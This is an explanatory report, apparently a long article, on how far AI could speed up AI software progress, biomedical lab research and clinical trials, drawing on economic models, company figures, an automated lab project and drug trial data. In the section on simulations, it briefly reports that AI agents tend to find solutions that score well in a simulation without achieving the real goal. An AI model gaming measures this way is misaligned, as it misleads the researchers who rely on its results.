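| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 times | 96 times | 42,000 times | none |

The four cases are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but with a million times the results range from under 6 to 42,000. A laboratory in the early stages of automation might therefore be unable to tell from its own progress whether a cap lay ahead. The cap is also a poor guide to what a company would get in practice, since a thousandfold increase in labour gives only a third of the 32-fold maximum.

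### Whether estimates from factories apply

Forethought cites economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the pace of AI software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, had pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. That would cap the pace at about six times today's, too low for anything most people would call an explosion. Forethought thinks such estimates are a weak guide to AI research.

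Forethought's case rests partly on the limits of the economic data. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or millions, a range in which nobody has tested the formula. The data also cover firms that hired more workers, rather than firms whose workers became smarter or thought faster. Forethought mentions a survey of eight AI researchers who compared a company where everyone was as good as its median researcher with one where everyone was as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second company would progress six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a formula that counts only the number of workers leaves out this effect.

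Estimates of ρ are also higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that when many new workers arrive, there are too few machines for them at first, and firms then invent production methods that use more labour and less machinery. Forethought expects fast-thinking AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks, where factories took years. That seems right for changes in planning and coding, but a new way of doing experiments would itself need some experiments before anyone could rely on it.

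A better argument is that the number of experiments researchers can run doesn't depend only on compute. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would then increase both labour and experiments, and the cap would rise as researchers approached it. Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are those near the size of the largest models, and that these experiments grow as the models do. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down.

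This answer is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers and the supply of chips both grew enormously in those ten years. The record therefore doesn't show what happens when the supply of chips stops growing. Chan and colleagues point out that some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software might not have appeared without the extra chips.

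Forethought also argues from the caps themselves. It considers a cap below 10 implausible, because abundant researchers could run smaller tests, stop bad ones early and tune every part of the system. It adds that AI could improve by several routes, only one of which has to avoid the shortage of compute. These are judgements informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought accepts that a sceptic could say the cap really is low. It settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone produces at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it) within a year.

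### What the laboratories' own data show

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI laboratories, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to the ρ above by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so there is no cap if σ is above 1.

The method estimates σ from how companies respond to prices. A company that minimizes its costs will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If a 1% rise in this ratio goes with a rise of more than 1% in compute per employee, σ is above 1 and compute and labor are substitutes.

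When Whitfill and Wu treated compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

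The answers differ because the prices of compute and experiments moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a substitute gets cheaper. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share on experiments, as buyers do when they cannot replace an input that has become more expensive.

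Laboratories can then go on replacing compute with thought as long as tests on small models provide reliable evidence about much bigger ones, but not if useful tests have to grow with the largest models. If a useful test always takes, say, a hundredth of the compute of the largest training run, more efficient software wouldn't help. It would reduce the compute needed for the tests and the largest run in the same proportion, so a laboratory could still do only the same number of tests for each such run. Learning to extrapolate from ever smaller tests would help, and researchers already do some of this with "scaling laws", formulas that predict a large model's performance from a series of small ones.

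Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout their data, and they say the estimate that relies on it could be badly wrong. Their headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

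The estimate of 2.58 is also less stable than it appears. Whitfill and Wu say that their robustness checks did not change the results qualitatively, but when they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell below 1, to 0.89. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could easily be 1 or slightly more. Even taken at face value, 0.89 implies a cap of over 300 times today's pace if labour and compute have equal weight, so compute would hardly limit progress for a long time.

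### Returns to research effort

Even if compute is no obstacle, progress could slow because researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month and a certain number of papers doubles the software's efficiency. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers.

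Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes two papers, which one researcher can write in two months, and each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months, and if the one after takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the work grows faster than the workforce. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half. If every further doubling also needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, the software would then become infinitely good after eight months, but real progress would reach some physical limit first.

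Economists use a number r, the returns to research effort, to describe the balance between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of research. Each time total research effort doubles, software improves by a factor of 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and slows if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 if each doubling of software performance needs three times as many papers as the one before, and about 1.7 if it needs one and a half times as many.

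An r below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but software could still improve quickly for about a year. Forethought calculates that if software doubled in the first month after full automation and r were 0.7, it would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing down. Forethought guesses that the best systems now improve at roughly that rate, including the gains from new chips and rising budgets.

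Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models is about 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, start well below 1.

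Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly AI software would improve if the average values of Ho and Whitfill's parameters held and nothing else limited progress. They start from the finding that better software currently halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every 4.5 months. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings would take 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

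Ho and Whitfill themselves distrust the inputs to such calculations. Papers on language models leave out ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in today's models, which owe much to work on computer vision. So they tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. With a weight of two thirds on computing power, total research effort grew at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold.

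They then allow for the shortage of compute for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, extra AI researchers bring only a third of the benefit they otherwise would. The central estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, and even the top of the range for language models is barely above 1.

This adjustment would be conclusive if better software did nothing for experiments. If better software means that useful experiments need less compute, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers, and much of the cut disappears. The estimates of r therefore depend on the same unknown as Whitfill and Wu's two values of σ. Ho and Whitfill propose to investigate this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover, and by testing how well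 methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They acknowledge that the second test must end with a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

### Research that cannot be divided up

Most of these models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so in the models, enough researchers could improve the software by any amount in five minutes. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He uses the example of a robot factory, which won't be twice as productive in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers join its staff. The engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, and they'll probably need several rounds before the factory produces more robots.

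Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of a factory would count, because engineers could test many changes on it at once, and so would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. In his model, either researchers or parallelization technology limits research, whichever is scarcer. For example, ten thousand AI researchers with tools that can coordinate only five hundred would do the work of five hundred.

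In AI research he sees two obstacles. The first is serial depth, meaning that training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten a single experiment. The second is coordination, the problem behind Brooks's law, since even a million researchers have to share results and combine their work.

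AI has advantages in coordination because new copies start with everything the old ones know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects the switch from people to machines to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, but he doesn't think it would remove the limit on that number. Unlike people, copies of a current AI model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to produce more varied AI researchers eventually.

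What happens after full automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases.

- It improves at least as fast as the effective research workforce grows. The standard models then hold, and they predict an explosion if r is high enough.
- It improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology that the research is meant to improve. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
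- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the rate of progress, but the rate doesn't keep climbing.

Nobody knows which case applies, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time. The problem might be making NanoGPT, a small language model often used for experiments, cheaper to train. If 1,000 agents made little more progress than 100, the extra 900 would mostly be duplicating work or getting in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the useful group size grows. Without a fixed time limit, researchers couldn't easily separate the effects of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem.

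NanoGPT is convenient to study because each training run is short. That also makes the experiment a poor test of serial depth at full scale, where a run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new generation of AI had to wait for such a run, there could be at most four generations a year, however capable the researchers were. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop quickly approaches zero. He adds that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity in this way, so a limit on cycle time still leaves room for very rapid progress.

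Developers can shorten the cycle somewhat. Chan and colleagues mention improving an existing model through repeated further training instead of starting afresh, and using more efficient methods to reach a given ability with less training. If training became four times as efficient, a company could train a model as good as its last one in three weeks instead of three months, or spend the full three months on a much better one. Only the shorter run speeds up the cycle, and it brings a smaller improvement each time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

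### What AI companies measured in 2026

Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic says the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code the company approved, up from low single digits in January 2025.

These figures are shares of the work, so they don't directly measure how much faster the company moves. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. METR found a larger speedup: Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast over the past year as before. Either AI also sped up work that people still led, or something else, such as extra chips, contributed. Researchers who no longer type the code still have to decide what to test and wait for the run to finish.

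Besides the figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, OpenAI reports faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter, according to DeBardeleben. If compute for experiments had been fixed and already fully used, adding AI labour would not have raised the number of experiments unless each one used less compute. But OpenAI's compute was growing, which may explain part of the rise, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether AI labour had substituted for compute. The quality of AI work also matters, and Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people solve in hours or days.

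In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating by itself. They break the feedback loop into links and assign each an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. In an invented example, if AI that is 1% better made research 0.5% faster, and research that is 1% faster made the next AI 0.8% better, the original 1% improvement would lead to a further improvement of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%, and the effect would die away. A weak link can therefore keep the loop from sustaining itself unless other links are strong enough to offset it.

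Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are still too weak to sustain acceleration on their own but are getting stronger. They also allow that AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without becoming equally good at other valuable work. In that case, even a strong loop might do little to produce the medicines and machines people hope it will bring.

In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the paper's numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They know least about how much an improvement in AI's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They think an acceleration might fizzle out for lack of data, experiments or computing power, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

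The companies already have some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r need figures on how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The companies could publish that split without running any new experiments. Without it, Whitfill and Wu had to infer the spending on experiments from one press report about one company in one year.

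## A laboratory biology project and the waiting it cannot avoid

More efficient software and faster chips shorten experiments run on computers, but a laboratory cannot shorten a mouse pregnancy, which lasts about three weeks. Biology research before human testing combines long stretches of reading, planning and analysis with experiments on cells and animals, so the time AI can save depends on how much of a project goes to each.

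Konstantin Hebenstreit and colleagues in Vienna offer a simple formula for this in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*:

research time = compressible time ÷ acceleration + non-compressible time

Compressible time covers everything that faster thinking or faster handling can shorten, and non-compressible time is the waiting that remains.

### A three-year project

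The worked example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months when the researchers can only wait. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, it takes 0.24 months, or about a week. If robots make the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, they take 0.36 months, or about 11 days. The waiting still takes three months, so the whole project takes 3.6 months and is ten times faster. Waiting's share of the project rises from 8% to 83%.

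Both speed-ups matter. The project would take 12.2 months with the faster thinking alone and 27.4 months with the faster laboratory work alone. Hebenstreit and colleagues think current AI could realistically double the speed of both thinking and laboratory work, which would shorten the project to 19.5 months.

The three months of waiting are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table below varies only the waiting, with thinking fixed at 24 months and compressible laboratory work at nine months.

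| Unavoidable waiting | Project today | Project with 100-fold and 25-fold acceleration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 33.5 months | 1.1 months | 30 times |
| 3 months | 36 months | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 12 months | 45 months | 12.6 months | 3.6 times |
| 24 months | 57 months | 24.6 months | 2.3 times |

With 12 months of waiting, even infinitely fast thinkers and robots would make the project only 3.75 times faster, as Amdahl's law implies. A better AI would then help mainly by finding a plan with less waiting. The formula doesn't cover this, because Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out simulations that replace experiments and AI that chooses fewer experiments. If a better plan halved the three months of waiting in the original example, the project would take 2.1 months and be 17 times faster.

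### Where the factors of 100 and 25 come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues searched the literature for measured or claimed accelerations and found 20 values in 16 publications, eight for thinking and 12 for physical work. They chose 100 for thinking and 25 for physical work, both from the upper part of these values.

Five of the eight values for thinking lie between 1.3 and 3, and some concern consulting, office writing and programming rather than biology. The factor of 100 therefore depends on the other three, which lie between 130 and 225. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles on scientific topics in eight minutes, while Wikipedia editors report needing 10 to 40 hours. Another took five minutes to find which genes were more active in some samples than in others, a job for which two bioinformatics facilities quote 10 to 12 hours. The third ran whole computational studies in about eight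 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks.

Applying such a factor to all 24 months of thinking assumes that every part of it speeds up equally. If a tenth of the thinking stayed as slow as it is today, the thinking would take 2.6 months in total instead of 0.24, and the whole project would be six times faster rather than ten.

The 12 values for physical work come from a mix of sources. Three are from one protein-engineering study, whose robots took six months to finish a project that normally takes six to 12 months. The two higher values from that study are estimates of what better planning and non-stop operation could achieve. Two more values come from a company that sells access to an automated laboratory, and another comes from an anecdote about a PhD student who repeated years of earlier work in a week.

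Several of the values also measure how many experiments a laboratory completes, not how long each one takes. A mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person who needs half a day for each. But the robot worked on 16 samples at a time. If it finished each batch before starting the next, a batch took about four and a half hours, roughly what a person needs for a single experiment.

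One materials platform cut the time for sintering, the heating that fuses a powder into a solid, from between two and six hours to ten minutes. Steps that involve living cells are harder to shorten, because heat or chemicals outside the cells' usual range change how they behave or kill them.

### What eight researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers. Each answered about a project they had led or coordinated and published in a journal such as *Nature* or *Immunity*. These projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the worked example, and experiments accounted for 27% of the time.

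Seven of the eight thought 25-fold faster experiments were an overestimate. Seven also thought a 100-fold speedup was too high for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments said the same. They found a 100-fold speedup more believable for data analysis and writing. Five of the eight thought it was plausible for data analysis. Four thought it was plausible for writing the manuscript, and two others thought it was too low.

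The survey answers about experiments conflict with the model less than they seem to, because the survey asked about experiments as a whole, including any waiting. In the worked example, the 12 months of laboratory work shrink to 3.4, a speedup of only 3.6 times, so a researcher could accept every number in the example and still call 25-fold an overestimate for experiments. The doubts about hypotheses and design are a more serious disagreement, because those tasks consist of thinking.

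Three of the eight rated biological and physical time limits as crucial, but one rated them minor and another insignificant. One respondent explained that taking blood from 200 people needs a certain amount of time, and another that the study measured an effect three months after treatment. A third described a project that spent 12 months on experiments optimising the wrong thing, and wasn't sure that an AI with human-level judgement, only faster, would have avoided the mistake.

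Eight people are too few to show how common any of these opinions is, and they saw the published acceleration figures first, which may have influenced their answers. The survey also didn't ask how much of the laboratory time was unavoidable waiting, although the model's result depends on that number more than on any other.

It is also unclear how much of a project counts as thinking. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Blekhman gives an example in which reading the literature and generating hypotheses take only 5% of a project. In the surveyed projects, these two tasks took about 9%. Hebenstreit and colleagues get 73% by also counting design, analysis, interpretation, writing, ethics approval and publication.

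Publication took 19% of the time. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review lasted 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends about six hours on each round. Most of that delay is institutional and would disappear if every reviewer responded immediately.

### How long cells and animals take

The table gives typical textbook times for common kinds of waiting, along with one way to avoid each and the cost of doing so.

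| What researchers wait for | Typical time | A quicker replacement | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria dividing | About 20 minutes for well-fed *E. coli* | A liquid with the working parts of burst cells | Growth, and whatever else needs a whole cell |
| Human cells dividing | About a day for many cell lines | Yeast, which divides in about an hour and a half | Genes and controls that yeast lacks |
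| A new generation of mice | 9 to 11 weeks, from mating to sexual maturity | Organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells | The immune system, blood flow and contact between organs |
| Tumours growing in mice | Weeks if implanted, often months if they arise in the animal | An early marker, such as whether tumour cells stop dividing | Knowledge of whether the tumour returns or spreads |
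| Mice growing old | Two to three years | Roundworms, which live two to three weeks | Much of what makes mammals age, including most cancers |

Differences in how fast cells divide add up because an experiment usually needs many divisions. One cell needs 20 doublings to become a million cells, which takes bacteria less than seven hours and human cells about 20 days. Starting with a thousand cells skips half the doublings, and laboratories keep frozen stocks of cells partly for this reason. But a researcher who edits a gene often wants a population descended from a single correctly edited cell, and must wait for all 20 doublings.

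Suppose a researcher has one line of mice with an altered gene A and another with an altered gene B, and wants mice with two altered copies of each gene. The first cross produces mice with one altered copy of each. When these mature and mate with each other, about one pup in 16 has the right combination if the genes are on different chromosomes. The two pregnancies and the time the first pups need to mature add up to about three months. More cages would produce more of the right pups, but would not produce them sooner. Blekhman likewise writes that breeding a mouse colony with the correct genes takes many months.

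When an animal needs a larger combination of genetic changes, researchers can save generations of breeding by editing several genes in a fertilised egg. The first animals often carry different edits in different cells, so researchers usually breed another generation before relying on the animals. Organoids require no breeding, but some take weeks or months to mature.

In tumour experiments, using more mice can shorten the wait. If an untreated tumour doubles in volume every five days, a drug that completely stops its growth produces a twofold difference after five days and an eightfold difference after 15. Natural variation may hide the twofold difference in a few mice, but it averages out over many, so the researchers can stop early. But a tumour that shrinks in the first week may grow back in the sixth, and researchers have to wait to see that, however many mice they use.

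Ageing is the hardest of these waits to avoid. According to Blekhman, some disease models give a first useful result only once the animals have aged. A study can begin with 20-month-old mice if someone started raising them 20 months earlier, but it can then test only treatments given late in life. Researchers can get an answer much sooner by measuring chemical marks on DNA that change with age. But a drug might alter these marks without lengthening life, so researchers have to check them against actual lifespans before trusting them. Once they have done this for one type of treatment, they can reuse the marks for similar drugs, but a drug that works in a new way may need another long study.

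Simulations can also weed out weak candidates, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation without achieving the real goal. Organoids and early markers carry the same risk. An AI that uses a quick test to pick the ten best of 100,000 candidates will find good drugs, but also any candidates that happen to score well without working.

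Researchers can also test many variants in one experiment. In a pooled screen, they switch off a different gene in each of thousands of small groups of cells, grow all the cells together for a few weeks, and read the DNA to see which groups have become rarer. They therefore wait only once to test thousands of genes. The method is suited to measuring effects on a cell's own growth or survival, but not effects on its neighbours, because the groups share a dish.

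### What an automated laboratory achieved

Closed-loop laboratories, also called self-driving laboratories, use AI to choose each experiment based on the results of the last. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces their design to Eve, a robot for early drug discovery described in 2015.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a recent project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the working parts of burst bacteria instead of living bacteria. The language model GPT-5 wrote recipes that varied ingredients such as salts, sugars and the building blocks of RNA. Software checked that the recipes were feasible, and robots in Boston mixed them in plates with 384 wells. The test protein glows, so a machine could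 measure the yield from the brightness of each well. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round.

The six rounds took six months and tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. Additional tests brought the totals to about 36,000 recipes and more than 580 plates. The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698, and the yield was 27% higher. The $698 comes from another group's measurements, so differences between the laboratories may account for part of the gain.

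Besides loading the machines, the staff wrote the robots' protocols, reformulated ingredients and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Before the fourth round they also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data, and the paper that described the best existing recipe. Results improved sharply in that round, but so much had changed at once that it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's reasoning.

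The recipes may also work better for the test protein than for other proteins. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the savings have not yet been shown for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard gel test detected six and another test detected nine.

The mixtures usually had to stand for 20 hours. If all the plates in a round stood at the same time, six rounds required only 120 hours of waiting, or five days in six months. The rest of the time went on tasks such as solving technical problems, obtaining new ingredients and preparing materials. Plates also queued, and when the laboratory was busy some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Even the last three rounds, which were quicker, took about 20 days each. By the Vienna formula, almost the whole project was compressible,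 and with 20-hour rounds it could in theory have run at most about 36 times faster.

This is partly because cell-free synthesis avoids growing new cells for every test. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) finds only "selective higher-autonomy islands" in biology, where researchers have narrowed the question, settled the procedure and found a repeatable test with a measurable result. Cell-free synthesis fits that description well. A mouse model of a slow disease might also have a settled procedure and a measurable result, but a laboratory could not repeat the test every day.

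### More experiments or shorter ones

Ginkgo's robots tested about 200 recipes a day, yet GPT-5 could use the results of one round to plan the next only five times. The number of results per week and the time until the next result are different quantities:

results per week = experiments running at once ÷ weeks that each one takes

A laboratory with 300 dishes and a three-week experiment gets 100 results a week on average. With 3,000 dishes it gets 1,000 a week, but the first results still take three weeks. If the experiment took one week, 300 dishes would give 300 results a week, and the researchers could use the results of one experiment to plan another every week instead of every three weeks.

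More dishes can still shorten a project a great deal when the researchers know all the candidates in advance. Testing 1,000 compounds in batches of ten, at three weeks per batch, takes almost six years, while testing them all at once takes three weeks. This helps only if the laboratory can expand as fast as the list of candidates. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without investment in that expansion, AI will simply move the backlog to the laboratory bench.

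Extra capacity can save time even when each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose a researcher has three yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next experiment. The researcher could run the first experiment, both possible second ones and all four possible third ones at the same time, then ignore the irrelevant results. That takes seven experiments instead of three, but the researcher waits only once. With ten questions, it takes 1,023 experiments. The method fails if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as the offspring of a particular mouse.

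Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, is trying to shorten the cycle, and says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that most of the work went into the laboratory rather than the AI. Capable built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby, which removes shipping, queues and paperwork. A laboratory that finishes a cycle every day can learn from 30 cycles in a month. A day is long enough to measure how much of a drug reaches a mouse's blood, but not to see whether the drug prevents a disease that takes months to develop.

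## Clinical trials: how long it takes to test a drug in people

A drug that works in cells and mice may do nothing for patients, and developers usually find out only by giving it to people and waiting. Regulators approve about one in twelve of the drugs that enter human trials. Trials take up most of the time between a drug's design and its approval, so they limit how quickly AI-designed drugs can become medicines.

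### The phases and their success rates

Developers usually test a drug in three phases, and a regulator then reviews the results. The averages below come from a study of the years 2011 to 2020 by BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, and two partners.

| Stage | What happens | Average duration | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | A few dozen people, often healthy, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety and dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
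| Phase 2 | Dozens to hundreds of patients take it, for a first sign of whether it works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds to thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

The stages add up to 10.5 years, and multiplying the four success rates gives 7.9%. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives the same success rate and a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story from October 2026, puts the approval rate at around 12%, while *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives less than 5% for cancer drugs. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate. For neurological and psychiatric drugs, *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) lists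 success rates of 48.2%, 29.0% and 50.5% in phases 1, 2 and 3.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

Rentosertib is further along in development than any other drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, is testing it against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years.

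*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work. The team gave its software molecular data from patients' tissue, along with scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. The software ranked an enzyme called TNIK as the best target, although nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. A second program proposed molecules that would fit into the enzyme, and chemists made and tested some of them. The first molecules that bound well dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in liver tests, so the team improved them over further rounds.

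Getting from target to a candidate ready for safety testing took about 18 months. How much time AI saved depends on the comparison. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of two and a half to four years for nominating a candidate, whereas *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* uses at least five to six years for the whole path from discovery. According to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026), Insilico's founder said that this stage typically takes four and a half years, that working in China saves about two of them, and that AI and China together can cut it to nine to 12 months. By his figures, AI alone makes discovery about three times faster.

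After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico began a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo. Enrolment started in June 2023 and took up to nine months, and the last patient finished in August 2024. The trial lasted 14 months, although each patient was treated for only 12 weeks.

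The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 patients on placebo. The difference is about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from those intervals gives it a range of about −10 to 250, which just includes no effect.

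Small groups are especially risky with such a variable measurement. In two patients, lung capacity had differed by more than 600 millilitres between the screening visit and the start of treatment. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that the investigators called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well. The trial is expected to finish at the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

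| Stage of rentosertib's development | Time | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | About 18 months | Yes, by one to four and a half years on the estimates above |
| Candidate to first human test | About 12 months | No clear evidence |
| Phase 2a | 14 months, with 12 weeks of treatment | No clear evidence |
| Gap before phase 3 | 25 months | No clear evidence |
| Phase 3 | About 40 months expected, with 52 weeks of treatment | No clear evidence |

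### Whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often

AI could also help by sending better drugs into trials. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed phase 1 had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. That is a success rate of 88%, compared with a historical range of 40–65%. In phase 2, the rate fell to about 40%.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI-designed drugs have an advantage in phase 1 because of what that phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a molecule and how their bodies absorb and remove it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. The phase 1 advantage may also partly reflect cautious choices, since critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence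 in Cancer Drug Discovery* point out that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

Whether 40% is good also depends on the comparison. The original analysis compared it with a historical phase 2 rate of about 40% and found no advantage. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29%, but noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If the true rate were still 29%, four or more successes in ten trials would happen by chance about a third of the time. A newer figure of 45%, in PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, also comes from limited data.

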